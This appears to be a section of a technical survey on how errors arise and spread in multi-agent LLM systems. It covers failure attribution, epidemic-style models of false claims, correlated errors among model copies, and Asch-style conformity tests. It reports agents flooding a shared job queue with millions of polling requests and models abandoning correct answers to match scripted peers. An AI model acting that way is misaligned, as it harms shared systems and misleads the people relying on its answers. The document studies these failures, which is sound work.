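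The step that caused a failure is harder to identify than the agent responsible, partly because one agent may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Missing information explains some of the low accuracy. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such records. They collected 220 failed runs with the complete inputs. Their standard method uses an agent to search the record. Given only outputs, it named the right agent in 54% of runs and the right step in 17%. With the full record, accuracy rose to 65.9% for agents and 30.3% for steps. Letting the method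 rerun parts of the job to check its diagnoses raised accuracy slightly further, to 66.7% for agents and 33.3% for steps.

These figures are for cases where the method also received the correct answer to the task. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers often do not have that answer. Without it, the results from the full record fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

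Early mistakes were harder to find in Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs specialist agents. The method located the decisive step in 8% of cases when that step came in the first third of the run, compared with 52% when it came in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may go unnoticed until much later, when other agents' work based on it fails. If so, attribution is least accurate for errors that have had the most time to affect other agents' work.

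More recent methods are more accurate. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a method that identifies the agent responsible for a failure in 72.3% of cases, but the responsible step in only 50.0%. The method first filters the record to separate likely starting points from later consequences, which raised step accuracy by 8.1 points.

Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which agent and step caused a failure. Before discussing their labels, the experts who annotated Chen and colleagues' runs had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers also define the cause differently. Suppose a worker in the discount-code job wrongly reports that prices are in dollars, and a reviewer whose job is to check the price format approves the code. Zhang and colleagues would blame the worker,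 because correcting the report would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the system could still have recovered until the reviewer missed the error.

Even a correct attribution does not establish that interaction between agents caused the failure. Forty-four of the 220 runs came from a system with only one agent, whose planning and tool-using parts Chen and colleagues treated as separate components. The method can locate a bad step in these runs as well as in runs with several agents.

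Some interaction failures can't be traced to a single step. In the discount-code job, changing either the function or the checkout page would correct the price, so choosing the earlier step as the cause blames an agent only for writing first.

Correcting one step may also not be enough. For such cases, *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. This works if one mistake matters more than the others, but not for the five agents that each request 8 units from a server with a capacity of 20. If any one of them cuts its request to the minimum of 2, the total is still 34, so the five requests tie as the decisive error. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation* and attribute the outcome to all the agents together. EAIR's criteria also don't require choosing one agent to blame, because they identify the boundary where the agents' actions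 met. Here that is the rule for sharing the server, which a developer can change.

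## How one agent's error spreads to the others

A job that passes through many agents can fail often even if each agent is usually right. Suppose a chain has ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and the result is right only if every step is. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty steps, it is about 36%.

If a checker after each step catches a share d of the errors and the agent then fixes them, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 5% × (1 − d). Catching half of the errors raises the ten-step success rate to 78%, and catching 80% raises it to 90%. But checkers also flag correct work. If the checker that catches 80% of errors also leads agents to replace 1% of their correct steps with wrong ones, the success rate drops from 90% to 82%.

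The arithmetic is the same for agents that work side by side on separate parts of a job. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives that a group of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent, if each agent fails with probability p, their errors are independent, and a single surviving error ruins the result. With p = 5%, a group of ten agents fails 40% of the time, eight times as often as one agent. If a hub detects 80% of the errors, the group fails only about twice as often as one agent.

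Real errors are rarely independent. They tend to cluster in the hard jobs, so a chain can succeed more often than the calculation suggests. If every step is right in half of the jobs, and each step is right 90% of the time in the other half, the average accuracy per step is still 95%, but the chain now succeeds in 67% of jobs. A later agent may also catch an earlier mistake. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, this happened in most of the runs where a discount's status went wrong.

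A chain can also succeed less often than calculated, especially if the 95% was measured on correct input. Later agents work from summaries that may leave out details. If accuracy falls by one point per step, from 95% to 86% over ten steps, the chain succeeds only 37% of the time. A checker may also rely on the same mistake as the agent it checks, as the test agent did in the discount-code job.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

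Multiplying success rates shows how often something goes wrong, but not how far the error spreads. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread by following one false claim through a network of agents, as an epidemiologist follows a disease. The claim may contradict the facts, or the evidence in an agent's context may contradict it or fail to support it.

An agent *adopts* the claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action depends on the claim. In the discount-code job, the function agent adopts the claim that prices are in dollars by writing code that subtracts 5, even if the code never mentions dollars. An agent that repeats the claim only to reject it does not adopt it.

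The model gives each agent a probability of holding the claim and updates that probability once per round. The spread probability β is the chance that one agent's output leads a reader to adopt the claim in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim, whether because it forgets it, corrects itself or checks an outside source. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

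s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β s_j(t))].

The product ∏ runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term covers agent i already holding the claim and keeping it. The second covers agent i not holding the claim at first, then adopting it from the messages it reads. The square brackets contain the chance that at least one message persuades it, which is 1 minus the chance that every message fails.

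Take four agents that all read one another, with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the values that Xie and colleagues estimated for a mesh. One agent starts with the claim. After one round, each of the other three holds it with probability 0.37, because each has read one message that contains it. In the second round, each of these three can adopt the claim from the first agent, which still holds it with probability 0.975, or from the other two, which each hold it with probability 0.37. The term in brackets is

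1 − (1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)² = 0.52,

so the new probability is 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.52 = 0.69. After a third round it is 0.87.

If the three agents could read only the first agent, the figure after two rounds would be 0.59. The other ten points come from agents repeating to each other a claim they all got from the same source. In the model, every repetition is a separate chance to convince the agent reading it. A real agent might discount the repetitions if it knew they had one source, or it might trust the claim more because several peers seem to agree.

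### When one error takes hold

Xie and colleagues derive a condition for a rare claim to become more common in the early rounds:

β × ρ > δ.

Here ρ is the *spectral radius* of the network, which measures how strongly its links multiply something that keeps passing along them. Suppose each agent starts with a number and, in each round, replaces it with the sum of the numbers held by the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round, over many rounds.

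In a mesh of four, each agent reads three others, so the numbers triple each round and ρ is 3. In a star with a hub and four workers, a 1 on the hub becomes a 1 on each worker, and in the next round the hub adds these to get 4. The numbers grow fourfold every two rounds, so ρ is 2.

For the four-agent mesh, βρ is 0.37 × 3 = 1.11, far above the recovery rate of 0.025. The expected number of agents holding the claim rises from 1 to 2.085 in the first round. Growth then slows because fewer agents are left to adopt it.

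The condition fails for a one-way chain. The spectral radius ρ measures growth that can continue indefinitely, which requires a loop. A one-way chain has no loop, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth, whatever the value of β. But each agent can keep a claim and also pass it on, so the number of agents that hold it can rise from one to the length of the chain. With β = 0.92, the estimate for a chain, a claim that starts at the first agent and gets one chance at each link reaches the fifth agent 72% of the time. The spread ends at the last agent, which is often the one that delivers the result.

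Xie and colleagues define their layered network as a one-way chain and estimate β and δ for it, but they give no separate growth condition. A more useful measure for a developer is the probability that the claim reaches the last agent, which depends heavily on how much each agent reads. Suppose β is 0.5 and the chain has four agents. If each agent reads only the output of the one before it, the last agent adopts the first agent's claim 12.5% of the time. If each agent reads all the earlier outputs, the figure is 73%, even though the network still has no loops and its spectral radius is still zero. The second arrangement is common; in MetaGPT, for example, the final reviewer reads the requirements, the design and the code. This protects against lost details, but it also gives an early mistake several ways to reach the reviewer.

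### What the measurements show

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by running groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 runs for each topology. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted another agent as having adopted the codeword once that agent's output contained it exactly.

| Topology | Spectral radius | β | δ | Final share of agents with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
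| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some backward links | Depends on the links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The codeword reached most agents in every topology, but copying a codeword is different from believing a false claim. Agents have no reason to object to a meaningless string, so the low values of δ don't show that they fail to correct mistakes. Shekkizhar and colleagues provide better evidence of that failure, as they found no agent that repeated a query to test a peer's factual claim. Xie and colleagues also tested deliberately planted errors, which reached the final result anywhere from almost never to always, depending on the system and how the error was presented.

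Because δ is so close to zero, the growth condition is also of little use to a developer. Any β above 0.6% satisfies it in the five-agent mesh, and a condition that almost every connected system meets can't separate safe designs from unsafe ones. Xie and colleagues themselves call it a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

The model's curves follow the measured averages closely, but this is a fairly weak test. For each topology, the researchers fitted two parameters to four data points. They also started every agent in the model at the average share observed after the first round, instead of starting with one agent that held the codeword. The fit therefore tests how the total grows more than how the codeword spreads from one agent to the next.

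The estimate of β ranges from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain, so it seems to reflect more than how easily an agent accepts a claim. One plausible reason is that an agent in a mesh reads several messages that repeat each other. The model counts each one as an independent chance for the agent to accept the claim, which may lower the fitted β. Whatever the reason, a developer can't use a β measured in a chain to predict what would happen in a mesh. β is more useful for comparing versions of one system, for example with and without a defense that tracks claims as they pass between agents.

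The model also represents corrections only as a constant rate of recovery, although they might spread from agent to agent as errors do. If one agent opens the right file, the links that carried "prices are in dollars" to every agent can carry the correct claim, "prices are in cents", just as quickly. Fast communication is therefore harmful mainly if errors are more convincing than corrections or arrive much earlier.

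### Where the error starts

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice about where to find some data, much like the outdated code comment in the discount-code job. They tested six frameworks, using groups of three or four agents that included a reviewer. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the claim in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did.

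The claim spread about as far in every topology, but at different speeds. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it reached the workers as soon as the hub adopted it. In meshes, where every agent reads the same conversation, it reached all of them within three steps. A chain therefore leaves more time to catch an error before it has spread.

Where the error started made a much larger difference. In star networks, the adoption rate was 100% in both frameworks when the error started at the hub, but 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started with a worker. The hub is the orchestrator, so its mistake goes into every worker's instructions, whereas a worker's mistake reaches the other workers only if the orchestrator passes it on.

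The orchestrator's filtering of errors may not be the only reason for these low rates. In a group of four, one agent is 25% of the group, so a rate of 9.7% suggests the worker with the false claim often did not use it in its own output. LangGraph's supervisor also chooses which worker acts next, so a worker it never calls can't spread anything.

Even so, the result exposes a weakness of the model, which uses the same β in both directions along a link. With β = 0.67, the value from the codeword runs, a claim that starts with one worker in a four-agent star should reach about 70% of the group after two rounds. The comparison is rough because the codeword runs and the outdated notice are different tests, but the gap between the predicted and observed spread is wide. Workers probably accept an instruction from the orchestrator more readily than the orchestrator accepts a report from one worker.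 A model with a separate spread probability for each direction could represent this difference.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work accumulates. This makes sense in the discount-code job. Before anyone has written code, correcting "dollars" to "cents" changes one line in the instructions. Afterward, it also means rewriting the function and the tests. Their measurements don't test this, however. They counted the rounds of output that contained the error before someone intervened, and found 1.0 for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. A later intervention will usually produce a higher count, even if the error is just as easy to correct.

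The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) likewise argues that early statements act as anchors that later agents rarely dislodge. It also claims that safety depends on how agents interact rather than on how capable or well aligned each model is. The experiments with the outdated notice support the part about interaction but not the part about models, because they compare only frameworks and starting points.

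### Whether a group makes more errors than one agent

The best-known figure on this subject, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, comes from Kim and colleagues. Their study compares a single agent with four kinds of group. In independent groups, a program only joins the agents' outputs. Centralized groups have an orchestrator, decentralized groups debate in a mesh, and hybrid groups have an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers. The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, design and task, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

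Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the number of tokens each system could spend on reasoning. The match probably does not cover all the tokens used, because the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the centralized group, even though their success rates were almost the same.

Groups did much better on some tasks and much worse on others. In financial analysis, separate agents can study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. A single agent scored 34.9% and a centralized group scored 63.1%, an improvement of about 81%. PlanCraft, a planning task based on the game Minecraft, requires agents to make items in a fixed order, and each action changes what is available for the next. The single agent scored 56.8%, while the groups scored between 17.0% and 34.6%, which is 39% to 70% worse. On web browsing and office tasks, the best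 groups improved on the single agent by 9% and 6% respectively, while independent agents did worse than the single agent on both.

The largest loss on PlanCraft was for independent agents, which can't pass errors to each other, so spreading errors can't explain it. Kim and colleagues attribute the PlanCraft losses to dividing the token budget among agents. Each agent has fewer tokens for its own reasoning, and in a sequential task it must also track changes that a single agent would have in its context.

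The figure of 17.2 has a similar problem. An earlier version of the study, with 180 combinations and four sets of tasks, defined error amplification as the failure probability of the group divided by that of a single agent. The success rates in the same study imply very different numbers:

| Design | Reported error amplification | Share of tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
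| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

A ratio of 17.2 between these failure rates is impossible. The single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so a group that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. The limit from *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also rules out 17.2, since the independent groups had three agents and their ratio could be at most 3 under its assumptions. That paper nonetheless cites 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its theorem.

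The latest version clears up part of the confusion by separating two measures. The 17.2 figure is now called *trace-level* error amplification, which Kim and colleagues calculated by analyzing the tokens in the records of the runs. The other measure covers failures of whole tasks. An error in a record doesn't always affect the final result, so errors can increase much more than failed tasks.

Even if the 17.2 figure counts errors made along the way, it is hard to reconcile with other results in the study. Kim and colleagues report that, compared with a single agent, designs with an orchestrator or a debate reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%, while independent agents increased them by 4.6%. If a centralized group multiplies errors by 4.4 in one measure and reduces them in another, the two measures must count different things. The 17.2 figure does not mean 17 times as many wrong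 results.

The new version also weakens the evidence linking error amplification to performance. In the earlier version, amplification appeared to do more damage on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007). With two more sets of tasks, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.33). The amplification figures did not change. The study uses one fixed value per design for all six sets of tasks, so the additional tasks provide no new evidence about the 17.2 figure.

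The figure also does not measure how errors spread from one agent to another. In a Google post from January 2026, Kim and colleagues describe it as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result, and they write that errors "cascaded unchecked" in independent groups. But independent agents never read each other's output, so none can use another's error as a premise. Their mistakes enter the combined output because nothing removes them, which can happen without any error cascade.

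The difference between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests that an orchestrator removes many of its workers' errors. If checking were the only difference between the designs, the orchestrator would have to remove about 74% of them. However, it also divides up the work and directs several rounds of it, which may prevent some errors from occurring. An experimenter could separate these effects by keeping the orchestrator but stopping it from checking the workers' output.

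Whether independent agents do worse than a single agent may also depend on the model. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web browsing. With GPT-5.2, independent agents scored 35%, against 45% for a single agent, but with Gemini 3.0 Pro they scored 40%, against 36% for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the orchestrator can stop the workers' mistakes, while Xie and colleagues show that its own mistakes spread to all the other agents. In the discount-code job, the orchestrator could have kept the error out of the function, the page and the tests by checking the reported price format against the shop's code before passing it on.

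## Why copies of one model make the same mistakes

Agents in a group can all make the same error without passing it to one another. Suppose three agents look up the shop's price format without communicating. If each opens the file with the outdated comment, all three report that prices are in dollars, and they vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Adding agents protects against errors only to the extent that the agents make mistakes in different cases.

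### What a vote should buy

The classic argument for redundancy is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It applies to voters who choose between a right and a wrong answer, are each right with the same probability p, and make their errors independently. If p is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. For an odd number of voters n, the majority is right with probability

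P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where the sum runs over every k that is more than half of n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. With eleven such agents, the figure rises to 92%. But if the five always give the same answer, their majority is right only 70% of the time, and the developer pays for four agents that don't improve accuracy. Voting can even lower accuracy when agents are usually wrong. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

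### Counting effective votes

Copies of a model that have the same context generate their answers separately, so on any single question their answers are independent draws from the same probabilities. But those probabilities change from question to question. The model may answer one question correctly almost every time and give the same wrong answer to another almost every time. Across many questions, the copies' errors are therefore correlated, and when one copy is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

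The correlation between two agents' errors, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always succeed and fail together. When each agent is wrong 30% of the time, both are wrong on 9% of questions if ρ is 0, on 19.5% if ρ is 0.5, and on 30% if ρ is 1. The *effective number of voters* converts this correlation into a count of independent voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

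Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent agents. As more agents join, this number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on combining unreliable problem solvers, points out that a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

The effective number describes how widely the share of right votes varies between questions, but this does not fully determine how often the majority is right. Suppose a model is certain of its answer on half of the questions, so all five copies agree, and they are right 70% of the time. On the other half, each copy is independently right 70% of the time. The correlation is 0.5, and the majority is right 77% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice from language models, instead assumes that the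 chance of being right varies smoothly between questions. Under that assumption, with the same correlation, the majority is right 72% of the time.

In the example with 77%, a thousand copies would still be wrong on 15% of questions, because the model always answers those incorrectly. *Odds Law* proves more generally that as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

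### How often models fail together

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers and 0.42 between the different models. Sharing a maker made a smaller difference. Among 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation on a mix of fairly easy tests was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them. On a harder test, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

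Panels of different models contain fewer independent opinions than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items may be ambiguous rather than difficult, in which case the models share a reading that most people reject.

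Correlations can be much higher when models make predictions from similar information. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about the same stocks on the same days, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, five percentage points less than if their errors had been independent.

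Each row of the following table applies the formula to a group of five. The tasks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the groups.

| Who answers | Study | Error correlation | Effective voters among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, repeatedly | Chen | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Different models of similar accuracy | Chen | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| Judges from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Forecasters from three makers | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.2 |
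| Stock pickers from three makers | *Unanimously Bullish* | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Averages over pairs also don't show how often every model gets the same question wrong. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. Voting can't correct these failures, because no agent has proposed the right answer. On a multiple-choice science test, at least one model was right on each of 130 questions, perhaps partly by guessing. When Chen removed the answer options, all of the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Agents in working systems mostly face tasks without listed options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often they all fail together.

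### Whether better models share more errors

In the studies that have measured this, models' errors become more correlated as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did this 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

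Two accurate models could appear similar because both are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore subtracted the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The remaining similarity still rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

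Mistakes in the answer keys might explain part of this pattern. If a key marks the wrong option as correct, good models that choose the right option will appear to share an error. Both studies also used models released by early 2025. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) provides more recent evidence from seven models that responded to 64 trading scenarios. Pairs of more capable models traded more alike, even after the analysis controlled for the stock's underlying value and for shared providers. The sample of models is small, but the result is consistent with the two earlier studies.

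Better models can make fewer shared mistakes even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Both are wrong on 15% of questions. If two better models are each wrong on 10% of questions, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 6%. But the second of these better models is right on just 36% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 49% for the weaker pair, so adding a second model catches a smaller share of the errors.

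### When agents take the same action

Copies of a model take similar actions as well as giving similar answers. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When another group was told to make something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile its own code. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar problems, even though they could talk to one another.

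Whether making the same choice does any harm depends on how the agents' choices combine. In the discount-code job, it helps if the function agent and the page agent interpret "apply the discount" the same way, and the checkout page failed because they didn't. But if both agents decide to rewrite the same file, their edits conflict.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and people on open questions, such as naming a city. Each participant answered without communicating with a partner. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When different answers earned the reward, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but this fails when both copies pick the same obscure answer.

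Making the same choice does more harm when more agents do it. In the *minority game*, agents choose between two sides at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) calculates when a good strategy fails because too many agents use it. If 75 of 100 agents run a weaker model that picks side A 60% of the time, on average 45 of them choose A and 30 choose B. The other 25 agents run a stronger model that predicts this imbalance and picks B 80% of the time, which adds 5 to A and 20 to B, so each side has 50 agents on average. With any more copies of the stronger model, B becomes the more crowded side on average, and favoring B becomes a losing strategy.

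Chong and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with 11 agents running two Gemini models. A single agent with the stronger model had a small and noisy advantage, but when six agents ran it, they did worse than the five running the weaker model. A simulated rule that ignored the crowd produced the same reversal, so the pilot is better evidence that acting alike hurts performance than that the stronger model had understood the crowd.

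In one case of congestion described by Anthropic, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that checked up to 30 times a second whether their jobs could run. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The request count exaggerates the number of jobs involved, because a single program checking at that rate would make 2.4 million requests in about 22 hours. Agents from different makers might also have flooded the queue, since checking more often benefits whichever agent does it. Similarity makes the problem worse because if some agents check aggressively, the others are likely to do the same.

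### How much variety lowers the correlation

These experiments mostly used agents with near-identical instructions. Agents in ordinary use have different histories, tools and makers, and Anthropic expects them to behave less alike than its own agents did. The evidence suggests that variety helps, but only if it changes the part of the context that the decision depends on.

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows most clearly how copies of one model can make the same mistake. Four copies of a model each decided whether to take part in a task, aiming for a third of the group to do so. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long string of digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat it as a random number and take part if its value fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When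 each copy had its own random identifier, the groups behaved almost as if the choices were independent. When all four had the same identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

Giving agents different identifiers did not always lead them to make different choices. Some common identifiers begin with the time of their creation, so those made in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Over 90% of agents given such identifiers took part. Mixing models from different makers might not have helped either, though Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups. Given the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected by chance.

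Varying the input can also make copies of a model less likely to share errors in judgment. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers at council meetings by three methods, each with a different form of input. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote reached 87.7% accuracy, higher than any single method. At least one other method shared each of the remaining errors, so the vote couldn't correct them.

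Giving agents different roles may change their wording more than their errors. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, estimated how many distinct lines of reasoning a group's answers contained from the similarity of their text. On a science test, personas such as "careful logician" raised the estimate from 1.20 to 1.35 but improved the accuracy of the group's vote by only 0.2 points. Mixing three models raised the estimate less, to 1.25, but improved accuracy by 2.5 points. The models were small, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

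Developers who mix model families can lower the correlation between models' errors and still leave most shared errors in place. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depends on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation, so adding a less similar model that makes more mistakes can cancel the benefit.

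Giving agents different tools may do more to prevent shared errors than giving them different personas, although these experiments mainly varied prompts and models. In the discount-code job, three models from three makers could all rely on the outdated comment if it is the only evidence they read. An agent that can query the shop's live database would find a $40 order stored as 4000, even if it is a copy of the agent that got the format wrong.

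## How peers' answers change one model's answer

Unlike the errors that copies of a model share, conformity can begin only after an agent has read its peers' answers. Most experiments on conformity adapt a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised for people in the 1950s.

### From Asch's lines to language models

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) describes Asch's experiment, in which one real participant sat with seven to nine people secretly working for the experimenter. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and the real participant answered after the others. The task was easy, but on some trials the others all named the same wrong line, and participants went along with them about 32% of the time. When one of the others gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

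In the version for language models, a model first answers a question alone. If it is right, the experimenter shows it a prompt in which several peers give the same wrong answer, and the model answers again. The conformity rate is the share of initially right answers that the model changes to the peers' answer. Experimenters script the peers' answers so that every model faces the same pressure, and these can look exactly like real answers to the model.

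In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this design on models with seven to nine billion parameters and found that conformity grew with the number of peers. When the peers gave random answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy hardly changed, however many peers there were. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the peers' agreement rather than the unfamiliar format of a group conversation.

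Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave the model a history with its peers. Their test, BenchForm, has 3,299 reasoning questions and six scripted peers. In the simplest misleading version, the peers give a wrong answer. In the *trust* version, they answer correctly in earlier rounds and wrongly in the last one, and in the *doubt* version they do the reverse. On average, five models lost 23.5% of their right answers in the simple version, 31.3% in the trust version and 47.2% in the doubt version.

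Weng and colleagues report all three figures as conformity rates, but the last one measures how often models moved away from the group. In the doubt version, the peers gave the right answer in the final round, so a model that lost its own right answer no longer agreed with them. The trust version is ambiguous too, because it makes sense to rely on peers with a good record. The models had to judge that record themselves, since nobody told them which earlier answers were right.

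Asking a model why it changed its answer does not reliably reveal conformity. When Weng and colleagues asked, Llama3-70B cited the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

### From one wrong peer to a unanimous group

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a much larger test on 23 downloadable models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They used the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA, which is harder, and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions without listing options. The prompt included the answers of one or four "other AI assistants". The table shows how often models switched from a right answer to the peers' wrong one.

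| What the peers answered | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, stated plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, stated as certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The models behind these averages varied widely. When shown four plain wrong answers on MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up 1.8% of its right answers and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat gave up 83.7%. A model that is steady on one test may not be steady on another, as Yi gave up 63.0% of its right answers on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA results also cover only a small share of its questions, because the models answered only 9.4% of them correctly on their own.

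Hussain and Nielbo argue that models conform most when they cannot check an answer for themselves. A model has little way to check a date or number it remembers. On SimpleQA, models gave up 77.5% of their correct answers when the answer was a number, compared with 59.8% when it was a person.

The study has no condition where the model answers again without peers, so some of the answers might have changed anyway. However, an average of 83.6% of the abandoned MMLU answers changed to the option the peers had named. If the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options, only a third would have.

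Another problem is that some of the right answers were lucky guesses, and a model that abandons a guess has not given up anything it knew. If a model knows the answers to a share K of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is K + (1 − K)/4. The models averaged 36.9% on GPQA, which implies that K is about 16% and that guesses account for the other 21 points. Guesses could therefore make up as much as 57% of the right answers on GPQA, compared with about 12% on MMLU.

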